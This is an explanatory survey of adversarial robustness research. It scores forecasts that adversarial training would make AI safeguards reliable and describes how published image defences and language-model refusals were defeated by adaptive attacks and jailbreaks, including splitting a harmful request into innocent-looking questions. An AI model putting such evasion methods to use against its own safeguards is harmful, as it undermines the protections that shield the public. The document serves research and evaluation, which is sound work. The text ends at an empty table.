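# Forecasts that adversarial robustness research would make AI safeguards reliable

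## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and how a forecast about them can be scored

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model err, and it often looks almost identical to one the model handles correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists work on such inputs from as early as 2004. The subject became a large field only after 2013, when researchers at Google and three other institutions found they could make leading image-recognition networks mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Research has since spread to language models, which developers train to refuse certain requests. Some users look for wordings that get around the refusal.

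Researchers proposed remedies and had different expectations of them. Some thought that training a model on attacks would teach it to resist them. Others hoped that mathematical proof or larger models would help, while pessimists argued that the weakness would never go away. Whether these expectations were right matters to anyone who plans to rely on an AI safeguard against a determined attacker.

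### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it return a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum was too hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine, which found changes that worked for every network and image they tried. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a randomly chosen set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average alteration was only about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

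Random noise is much less damaging than adversarial changes. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, their network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Changes computed against one network also caused errors in others. The group split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Changes computed against a network trained on one half, then enlarged somewhat, made a network trained on the other half err 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a stand-in network without access to the target.

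Szegedy and colleagues tried to explain why a network that does so well on new test images fails on nearly identical ones. They guessed that adversarial inputs are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary input, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simpler explanation that relies only on a weighted sum.

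Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, answering "cat" when the total is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Suppose too that an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε. The worst the attacker can do to a cat picture is to lower every pixel whose weight is positive and raise every pixel whose weight is negative. Each of these changes pushes the total the same way, so the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixel values. The images in CIFAR-10, a much-used research dataset, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes n = 3,072. Take m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that is, 8 of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness. Then

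(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the weights are all of that size, each pixel value changes the score by at most about 0.0003, and no single change is visible. Together, the changes move the picture's score from +0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier now labels the cat a dog. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with equal-sized weights they typically move the score by only about 0.017, some 55 times less. The advantage of the chosen direction over a random one grows with the square root of n, so the attacker has a greater advantage with larger images.

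Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25, a large change that leaves the digits legible because they are nearly black and white. For deep networks, they used the gradient, a list of how fast the model's error rises as each pixel changes, in place of the weights. They then changed each image in a single step in the direction that raised the error. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks misclassified 87% of the altered images and gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

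The linear account has not held up as a complete theory. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, whereas the linear account assumes one. It is still true that many small, aligned changes can add up to a large one. The cause of adversarial examples in deep networks was still under study when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cited five earlier attempts to explain them.

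### Threat models

The rule that each pixel may move by at most 8/255 is an example of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know and how much effort they can put in. Carlini and colleagues divide threat models into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses these three headings. The attacker's goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. Their knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they have the whole model, to "black-box", where they can at most send it inputs and read the answers. The field follows Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and keeps secret only something the defender can easily replace, such as a key.

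A claim of robustness is of little use without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. If the attacker may repaint the whole picture, the claim is trivially false, because such an attacker can defeat any classifier. If the attacker's limits are left unstated, no experiment can refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack counts as a break only if it stays within the limits the defenders stated. An attack outside those limits may show that the defence is of little practical use, but not that the defenders' claim was false.

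Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within the threat model's limits. Researchers can't try every permitted change to an image, so they run the strongest attack they have, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while staying within the limits. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can find errors that this one missed.

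Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that pixel limits have little to do with real attackers. In one of their examples, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. Gilmer and colleagues order attackers by freedom of action, from those who may make only indistinguishable changes to a given input, through those who must preserve its content, to those who may submit anything. Carlini and colleagues grant that the pixel limit is highly artificial but defend it as a minimum test, since a model that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly not withstand freer attackers. A model that passes this test may still fail against those attackers. Good results on pixel-bounded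 robustness are therefore weak evidence for safeguards in general, while bad results are fairly strong evidence against them.

### Worst cases and adaptive attacks

Ordinary testing measures average-case performance, the share of typical inputs on which a system behaves well. Security depends on worst-case performance, which can be far worse. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who runs it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will most likely conclude that it never fails. An attacker can instead search for the failure and, if the search succeeds, produce it at will, however rare it is among ordinary inputs.

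*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) argues that worst-case accuracy hides real improvement, and proposes measuring how sparse the successful adversarial changes are. If a defence removed nearly all the adversarial changes around every image but left one around each, its worst-case accuracy would be 0%, the same as for an undefended model, and researchers would call it broken. The objection is strong when an attacker has few tries or little skill, but much weaker when one person can find the remaining change and share it.

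Estimating the worst case requires an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. For example, a defence might clean each image with a filter before classifying it, and the filter's arithmetic might yield no usable gradient. PGD then fails because it has no gradient to follow, and the model looks robust even though the harmful inputs still exist. But a cleaned image closely resembles the original, so an attacker who knows about the filter can estimate the gradient as though the filter were absent and continue the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes this case and several related ones.

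In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen published defences and lowered the accuracy of every one below the reported figure, even though nearly all had come with adaptive tests by their own designers. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the group concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Evaluating a defence is hard because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, whereas an attacker needs only one that does.

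### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which includes jailbreaks. *Position*, a paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes how jailbreaks differ from doctored photographs.

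With images, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the network answers "dog", the network is correct, and the limit on pixel changes exists to exclude such cases. With jailbreaks, the developer wants certain outputs, such as instructions for building explosives, never to appear, whatever the user types. That goal implies no limit on the input, so the attacker may write a role-play, a very long document or a string of gibberish. This puts jailbreaks at the unconstrained end of Gilmer and colleagues' range.

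Harm also has no formal definition. Unlike the correctness of a label, whether a paragraph would really help a bomb-maker is a matter of judgement, and people without the relevant expertise find it hard to decide. Researchers commonly use a second language model as the judge. Many of these automatic judges count every answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless, so two studies can report very different attack success rates for the same behaviour. It is also hard to score a case where a user pastes in a harmful text and gets the model to repeat it, because the user has obtained a forbidden output but learned nothing.

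Some researchers think this makes the defender's task easier, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not work out the correct answer for a disguised input. Rando and colleagues reply that a person can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combine the answers. That seems right, and it means that the outputs a model must avoid are harder to define than they first appear.

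### Marking a forecast

Forecasts are easiest to score when they include a number and a date. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, name two conditions for formal scoring: the event must be defined well enough to settle whether it occurred, and the forecaster must state a probability. In a large tournament on existential risk, participants gave probabilities for future scores on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that subject experts had given the actual result a 21.4% probability, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, had given it 9.3%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so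 0 is the best score and 1 the worst. Treated as a yes-or-no event, the MATH result gives the experts a poor score of 0.62 and the superforecasters a worse one of 0.82.

Most expectations about robustness appeared as sentences in papers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that their findings "suggest that secure neural networks are within reach". The sentence is hedged and includes no date or measure of "secure". It might mean that networks would soon withstand small pixel changes, that they would soon be fit for security-critical work, or merely that both were possible in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues were even more cautious. They saw a conflict between making models easy to train and making them resist attack, and added that "in the long run, it may be possible to escape this tradeoff", a claim that no event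 could prove wrong.

Forecasts worded like these can be scored only roughly, because the scorer has to fill in the missing terms and another scorer might fill them in differently. Muehlhauser (2019) found the same problem in older predictions in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One prediction from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no statement of how accurate they had to be. His sensible solution is that an imprecise forecast can still be judged firmly if it is true on every reasonable reading, or false on every one.

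Some forecasts are implicit. A team that publishes a defence and reports 60% robust accuracy against attackers with full knowledge of the model implies that later attackers under the same limits will not push accuracy far below 60%. This forecast has a measure and a number but no closing date, so one good attack can refute it at any time, while years without one only make it more credible.

Scoring each forecast requires establishing what the forecasters predicted, how they hedged it, what deadline they gave, and which measure they used. If they named a measure, it determines the score, even if another would have been more useful. If they named none but spoke of security, the fair reading is worst-case performance under adaptive attack. If they gave no deadline, the score has to be based on the record as of late 2026.

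A forecast counts as borne out if what it described happened on time, by the relevant measure. For a defence, people other than its designers must also have seriously tried to break it and failed. A forecast is partly borne out if a distinct part of it came true, or if the improvement was real but clearly smaller or narrower than the wording led readers to expect. It failed if the date passed without the event, or if an attack within the stated limits removed most of the claimed protection. It is undecided if its date has not arrived, if nobody has run the relevant test, or if reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts. Hedging reduces the penalty for a wrong forecast and the credit for a right one equally.

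The same procedure applies to pessimistic forecasts, with the burden of proof reversed. A single lasting success would refute the forecast that no defence will ever work, while a run of broken defences, however long, would support it without proving it.

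## Adversarial training of image classifiers, forecast in 2017 and measured since

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks generated against it. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 with their single-step attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues at MIT gave the method a precise objective and a stronger attack to train on, and concluded from their results that robust networks might be close. One of their two test datasets was CIFAR-10, where they let attacks change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Other researchers kept using that dataset and limit, so the forecast can now be compared with nearly nine years of measurements.

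### The objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues kept the loss but applied it to the worst permitted version of each image. They looked for

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ that the threat model permits. E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change that does the most damage to a given network. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, which is to choose weights for which even that change does little. Statisticians had worked on problems of this form since Abraham Wald's papers of the 1930s and 1940s.

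Many earlier defenders had aimed at particular known attacks, whereas this objective covers every permitted change. If the inner maximum is low enough for some image, no permitted change to that image can fool the network. But the maximum is hard to find, because a deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and a search that climbs from one starting point may stop on a low one. Training on the results of such a search would produce a network that resists weak attacks, and the measured loss would be lower than the true maximum.

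### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner problem. PGD starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image and computes the gradient there. It then moves every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss. If a step carries a pixel value outside the permitted range, PGD moves it back to the edge of the range, which is the "projection" in the name. It then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats.

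For training on CIFAR-10, the group used seven steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale and limited the total change in each value to 8. A pixel value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 95 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, six steps bring it to 107. The seventh would bring it to 109, so PGD sets it to 108. All 3,072 values in the image change this way at once, and the best direction for any of them can reverse between steps. The single-step attack cannot adjust for these reversals because it computes the gradient only once.

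Mądry and colleagues trained each network by running PGD on every batch of images, replacing the originals with the altered images and updating the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this under certain conditions. It shows that the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the weights can be calculated at the altered image that maximises the loss. The conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The researchers acknowledged this and relied on evidence from their training runs, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

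The results depended heavily on the attack used in training and also on the size of the network. When the permitted changes were large, networks trained on the single-step attack learned to handle the narrow set of inputs it produces but had no resistance to PGD. A small network trained against PGD on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, assigned every image to the same class, although it could learn the task well from ordinary images. As the group repeatedly doubled the network's size, its loss under attack fell. They explained that a simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that must also stay clear of a box around each point has to bend much more.

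### Why PGD looked like the strongest gradient attack

To find out how much PGD might be missing, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images, until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the runs had reached a great many distinct peaks. The end points were about as far apart as random points would be, and lay in directions nearly at right angles to one another.

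The group conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss than PGD does. Any far higher peaks would have to be rare enough for 100,000 attempts to miss them, and another gradient method would probably miss them too. Mądry and colleagues compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to withstand opponents with limited computing time. Nearly everyone in machine learning optimises with gradients, so an attacker restricted to gradients seemed a natural opponent to plan for.

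The argument has gaps, and the group acknowledged the main one, that isolated higher peaks might still exist. The evidence also came from few images and many runs of one algorithm, so it reveals little about how a different kind of search would perform. Still, the conjecture has held up well for the network they built. They reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 44.04%. That score comes from AutoAttack, a later suite of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD and at least one attack that needs no gradients. The listed network may be a near copy of the original, since its accuracy on clean images is 87.14% and the published figure was 87.3%. Either way, years of work on stronger attacks have lowered robust accuracy by less than two points, which bears out the group's implicit forecast that later attacks would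 not reduce it much. Few other defences from those years held up as well, as the 2018 results for rival defences showed.

### The results and the forecast

On MNIST, the group let attacks change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the single-step attack. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the hardest test, which ran PGD for 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

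CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as ships and horses, was much harder. The adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An ordinarily trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Theorists later tried to prove that such a loss is unavoidable. Attackers without access to the network did less damage. Accuracy was 64.2% when they computed their changes to the images on a separately trained copy, and about 86% when they used an ordinarily trained copy.

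In the paper's 2019 revision, the group made the forecast with varying confidence. They wrote in the conclusion that the findings "give us hope" that robust models "may be within current reach", which is more cautious than the introduction's sentence about secure networks. They called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but believed that exploring the same direction further "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset". They expected larger networks to help.

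The CIFAR-10 forecast is the easiest to score because it names a dataset and the paper defines the limit on the attacker elsewhere. It doesn't specify what accuracy would count as robust. The best available guide is the MNIST network, which the group called "very robust" at 89.3% accuracy. The group added that its CIFAR-10 experiments had not reached that level "yet", so a reader in 2017 could fairly have expected CIFAR-10 networks to come near that accuracy.

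### The record on CIFAR-10

Progress since then has been substantial but uneven. The table gives successive best results under the 8/255 limit, each at its best known value after all attacks RobustBench has recorded.

| Published | Best robust accuracy | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.04% | none |
| mid-2019 | 54.92% | outside images |
| late 2019 | 59.53% | outside images |
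| October 2020 | 65.87% | outside images |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | outside images |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| later in 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

In April 2026 the 2024 entry was still first. Every post-2017 record in the table used more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), training with outside images raised one network design's leaderboard score from 57.14% to 65.87%.

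Researchers later replaced outside images with synthetic ones, training an image generator and using it to produce millions of new images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reached 66.10% with 100 million synthetic images and no outside ones, just short of the record at the time. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% using the same network design and half as many images from a better generator, so image quality evidently matters as well as quantity.

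Mądry and colleagues were also right that larger networks would help, though on this evidence size contributed less than data. In the 2021 paper, networks trained with the same 100 million synthetic pictures scored 58.50% (small), 63.38% (medium) and 66.10% (large).

Some networks appeared to beat the record until someone attacked them in a way suited to their design. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds an operation to the record-holding network. The modified network scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, which would have been a new record, but an attack that worked around the added operation reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. A 2021 method built on the 66.56% network scored 71.28% on AutoAttack, then fell to 64.20% when attackers reused image changes computed on the underlying network. In both cases the addition made the network harder to test and slightly easier to fool.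 AutoAttack is a good standard test for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it can't replace an adaptive attack on an unusual one.

Success on CIFAR-10 has only partly carried over to harder tasks. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but a hundred classes, and its best robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66%, from a network published in 2023. That is slightly lower than the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

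### A predicted ceiling

By 2023, researchers had begun to ask how much additional computing power could raise these numbers. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) noted that the best networks were often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with big budgets. It described the state of the art as "still far from satisfactory", the same words Mądry and colleagues had used for a result about 25 points lower.

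The most detailed answer comes from the team that holds the record. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws, which are equations that relate a network's performance to the resources spent on training it. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of differing quality. One of their equations is

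L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images, while A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, so that better images lower E. They estimated that E is 0.56 with a good existing generator and would be 0.48 with perfect images.

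The equation also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between network size and training data. For high-quality images, the best number of parameters grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the budget, the network should therefore be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset about 3.3 times as large. By this standard, the previous record-holding networks were too large and were trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same computing budget as the earlier 70.69% network, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59%. They then set the 73.71% record with a larger budget.

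That success is good evidence for the equations near the range where the team fitted them. The equations also predicted the losses on two sets of synthetic images left out of the fitting. Their long-range predictions are less certain. When loss is converted to accuracy, the equations predict that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect data and unlimited computing. The team also took this level to be human performance. Getting close to it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which the team estimated at about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end AI chips. The record network took somewhat more than 10^21, so the prediction extends almost a billionfold beyond anything the team trained.

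An extrapolation of that length depends heavily on the form of the equation. The first form that Bartoldson and colleagues tried gave a floor of 0.48 for perfect images, and the second gave 0.52. More important, both equations describe one training method and one family of networks. The gains since 2017 came partly from changes, such as synthetic data, that a curve fitted to the 2017 method would not have included. The estimate is therefore a strong argument against reaching 90% by enlarging present methods, but a much weaker one against reaching 90% at all. Bartoldson and colleagues drew the first conclusion themselves when they called for more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

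### How people do on the same images

A floor above zero might mean that the equations are flawed or that part of the task is impossible. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, classified each image and stated whether their confidence was high or low.

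The team assumed that people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set was 90.46%, very close to the scaling law's ceiling, which works out to about 64% on the difficult images alone. GPT-4's accuracy was 44.12% on the difficult images and 85.31% overall.

Many of the remaining errors were reasonable. In some pictures the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition, and in others it had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of these the network and most of the participants made the same wrong choice.

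This undermines an assumption behind the 8/255 limit, that the right answer stays the same while the attacker changes pixels within it. The assumption usually holds for low-resolution pictures, but not always. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks computed against robust networks fool people more easily than attacks computed against ordinary ones. One encouraging interpretation is that robust networks rely more on features that people use, so an attacker has to alter those features to succeed.

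Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap remains about 17 points.

The human figures are rough. There were only three participants, all from the research team, and nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 easier images. People's accuracy on the difficult images was 25% lower for the attacked versions than for the clean ones, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean ones too. Some of the error that the team attributed to the attack would therefore probably have occurred without it. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. As the team pointed out, the figures do not measure how people would do against changes designed to fool them. The close agreement between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling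 is suggestive, but with uncertainties this large on both sides, it may be partly luck.

### Changes of other kinds

A network trained against one kind of image change will be exposed to others in use. In the first of two checks, Mądry and colleagues varied the limit on how much each pixel could change. At limits below the one used in training, their networks were at least as accurate as at the training limit, which is expected because the training limit also permits every smaller change. The MNIST network was trained at a limit of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply above that.

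Second, they measured changes by total size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A limit on total size lets an attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a total size of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. A total size of 4.5 is smaller, but it allows an attacker to turn about 20 pixels from black to white, which the original limit forbids. The MNIST network kept good accuracy at 4.5, a size at which some of the altered digits might confuse a person.

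That result is too uncertain to be encouraging, because it is an upper bound from PGD alone, on the easiest dataset in the field. The argument from 100,000 restarts concerned changes limited pixel by pixel, and it may not hold for a differently shaped set of changes. The objective refers only to changes in S, so the guarantee does not apply if an attacker makes a change outside S, such as rotating the picture or covering part of it.

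The forecast about CIFAR-10 has been partly correct. Robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 percentage points since 2017 through developments of the method that Mądry and colleagues proposed, and the gains have held up under serious outside attack. But after nearly nine years, the best network still fails on more than a quarter of attacked images, or about a fifth excluding invalid images. Its robust accuracy is well below the level that the group called "very robust" on MNIST.

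The wider claim that secure networks were within reach has proved wrong if "secure" means secure against worst-case attacks. An attacker can defeat the best available network on one small picture in four, with changes limited to 8/255. Mądry and colleagues hedged the claim, so the error is mild. If they meant only that secure networks are possible in principle, nothing since has refuted them.

### A contest with numbers and dates

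Most forecasts in this field have been vague, but in August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest for numerical ones on Hypermind, a prediction platform. Forecasters estimated the best published result on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10; MATH, which Steinhardt's research group had created; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge; and Something Something v2, a video-recognition dataset.

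Participants gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their stated uncertainty as well as their central estimates. They could enter until the end of September. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, with larger payouts for later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average reward was only about $20 for each benchmark and year.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

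| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short. Steinhardt called this "somewhat worrying" because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving quickly and their safety properties slowly.

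On the leaderboard, the shortfall looks worse than his description, "somewhat slower than expected". The network that scored 66.56% dates from March 2021, five months before the contest opened, and it was still the best result in June 2022. Forecasters had expected a gain of nearly four points by then. The forecast could have seemed right to anyone who looked only at AutoAttack, the standard test, where another 2021 network scored 71.28%, slightly above the forecast. A better attack cut that network's score to 64.20%.

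There are also reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one year. The robustness result was in the tail of the forecasters' distribution but inside their 90% interval, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were both outside theirs. As probability forecasts, the two capability predictions were much worse. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution participants could enter, and the rewards were so small that some participants may not have tried very hard. A single publication date can also matter a great deal. The 50.3% result on MATH appeared on the day the question closed, and a network reached 70.69% robust accuracy in 2023. The forecasters were about right on the size of the next robustness advance but expected it too early.

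The forecast of 70.4% failed as a central estimate for June 2022. That result doesn't settle the contest's predictions of robust accuracy for 2023 to 2025. Steinhardt's next review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored MATH and MMLU but not CIFAR-10. The contrast that worried him in 2022 therefore rests on one year in which robust accuracy stayed flat. It rose about seven points over the next two years, then stayed flat again until at least April 2026.

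## Published image defences and the attacks that broke them

Researchers proposed dozens of defences for image classifiers, including adversarial training. They usually reported a high robust accuracy or detection rate, and each figure was an implicit forecast. From 2016 on, a small group of researchers, always including Nicholas Carlini, tested these forecasts. They attacked 34 defences in five rounds, and only two kept the protection their designers had reported.

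### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last step turns the raw score for each class into a probability, usually by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. A class that scores 8 below the top class gets e^−8, or about 0.03%, of the top class's probability. Designers can first divide every score by a constant T, called the temperature, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

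Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network at a high softmax temperature and used its probabilities as labels for a second network, trained at the same temperature. A label such as "80% seven, 20% one" carries more information than "seven", and the team expected it to make the second network less sensitive to small changes. After training, they set the second network's temperature back to 1. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients an attacker would follow shrank by a factor of up to 10^30. The team called such networks "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings".

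Eight months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the tiny gradients to the arithmetic in the network's last step. A network trained at T = 100 learns raw scores about 100 times larger than usual, to compensate for the division by T. When T returns to 1, the scores stay large. If the correct class used to lead by 8, it now leads by 800, and the runner-up's relative probability is e^−800, or about 10^−347. Standard computer arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the loss becomes zero too. But multiplying every score by 100 does not change which score is highest, so the network can still make all the same mistakes.

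The original attack could avoid the vanishing gradient by using the raw scores, but it then gave changes in a very unlikely class as much weight as changes in the most likely one. The inflated scores made this flaw much worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 again before computing the probabilities, and made two other small changes to the attack. It then turned 96.4% of the digits into a chosen wrong class, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Distillation had given no protection, since the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network, although Carlini and Wagner had tuned it for distilled ones.

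That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method also resisted the single-step gradient attack. This was weak evidence for the defence, because that attack depends on the gradient that distillation suppresses. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks.

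### Ten detectors

A classifier that can't label an adversarial image correctly might still detect and reject it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to spot attacked images. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's inner layers, or checked whether the label stayed the same under blurring or added randomness.

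Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against a strong attack not designed to evade them, and six did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version the pair could train caught 81% of the stronger ones and rejected 28% of ordinary images. They then designed attacks to fool the classifier and the detector together, and none of the ten withstood them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

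Several detectors relied on quirks of how they were tested rather than on essential properties of adversarial images. One used the border pixels of MNIST images, which are nearly always zero in real images and slightly above zero in attacked ones. An attacker can leave the border pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images don't show this difference.

The best of the ten detectors ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and rejected the image if the outputs varied. It caught 95% of the strong attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with 60% of the images still detected, and designers who stopped testing there could have honestly reported that figure. Carlini and Wagner then required each image to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and 98% of the images evaded detection. The changes to the images had to be about five times larger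 on CIFAR-10 but were still invisible, and Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

### Hidden gradients

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues tested defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They covered all nine accepted papers that reported robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on what the group called obfuscated gradients, which stop PGD from finding the harmful inputs but don't remove them.

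A defence can deny an attacker a useful gradient in three ways. It may include a step such as rounding, which has no usable slope. It may alter the image or the network at random, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The group found a way around each. An attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for the rounding when computing the gradient, average the gradient over many random draws, or describe the image with different variables so that the long chain drops out.

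The table compares the accuracy under attack that designers reported with the accuracy left after the group's own attacks. ImageNet is a large collection of full-size photographs.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
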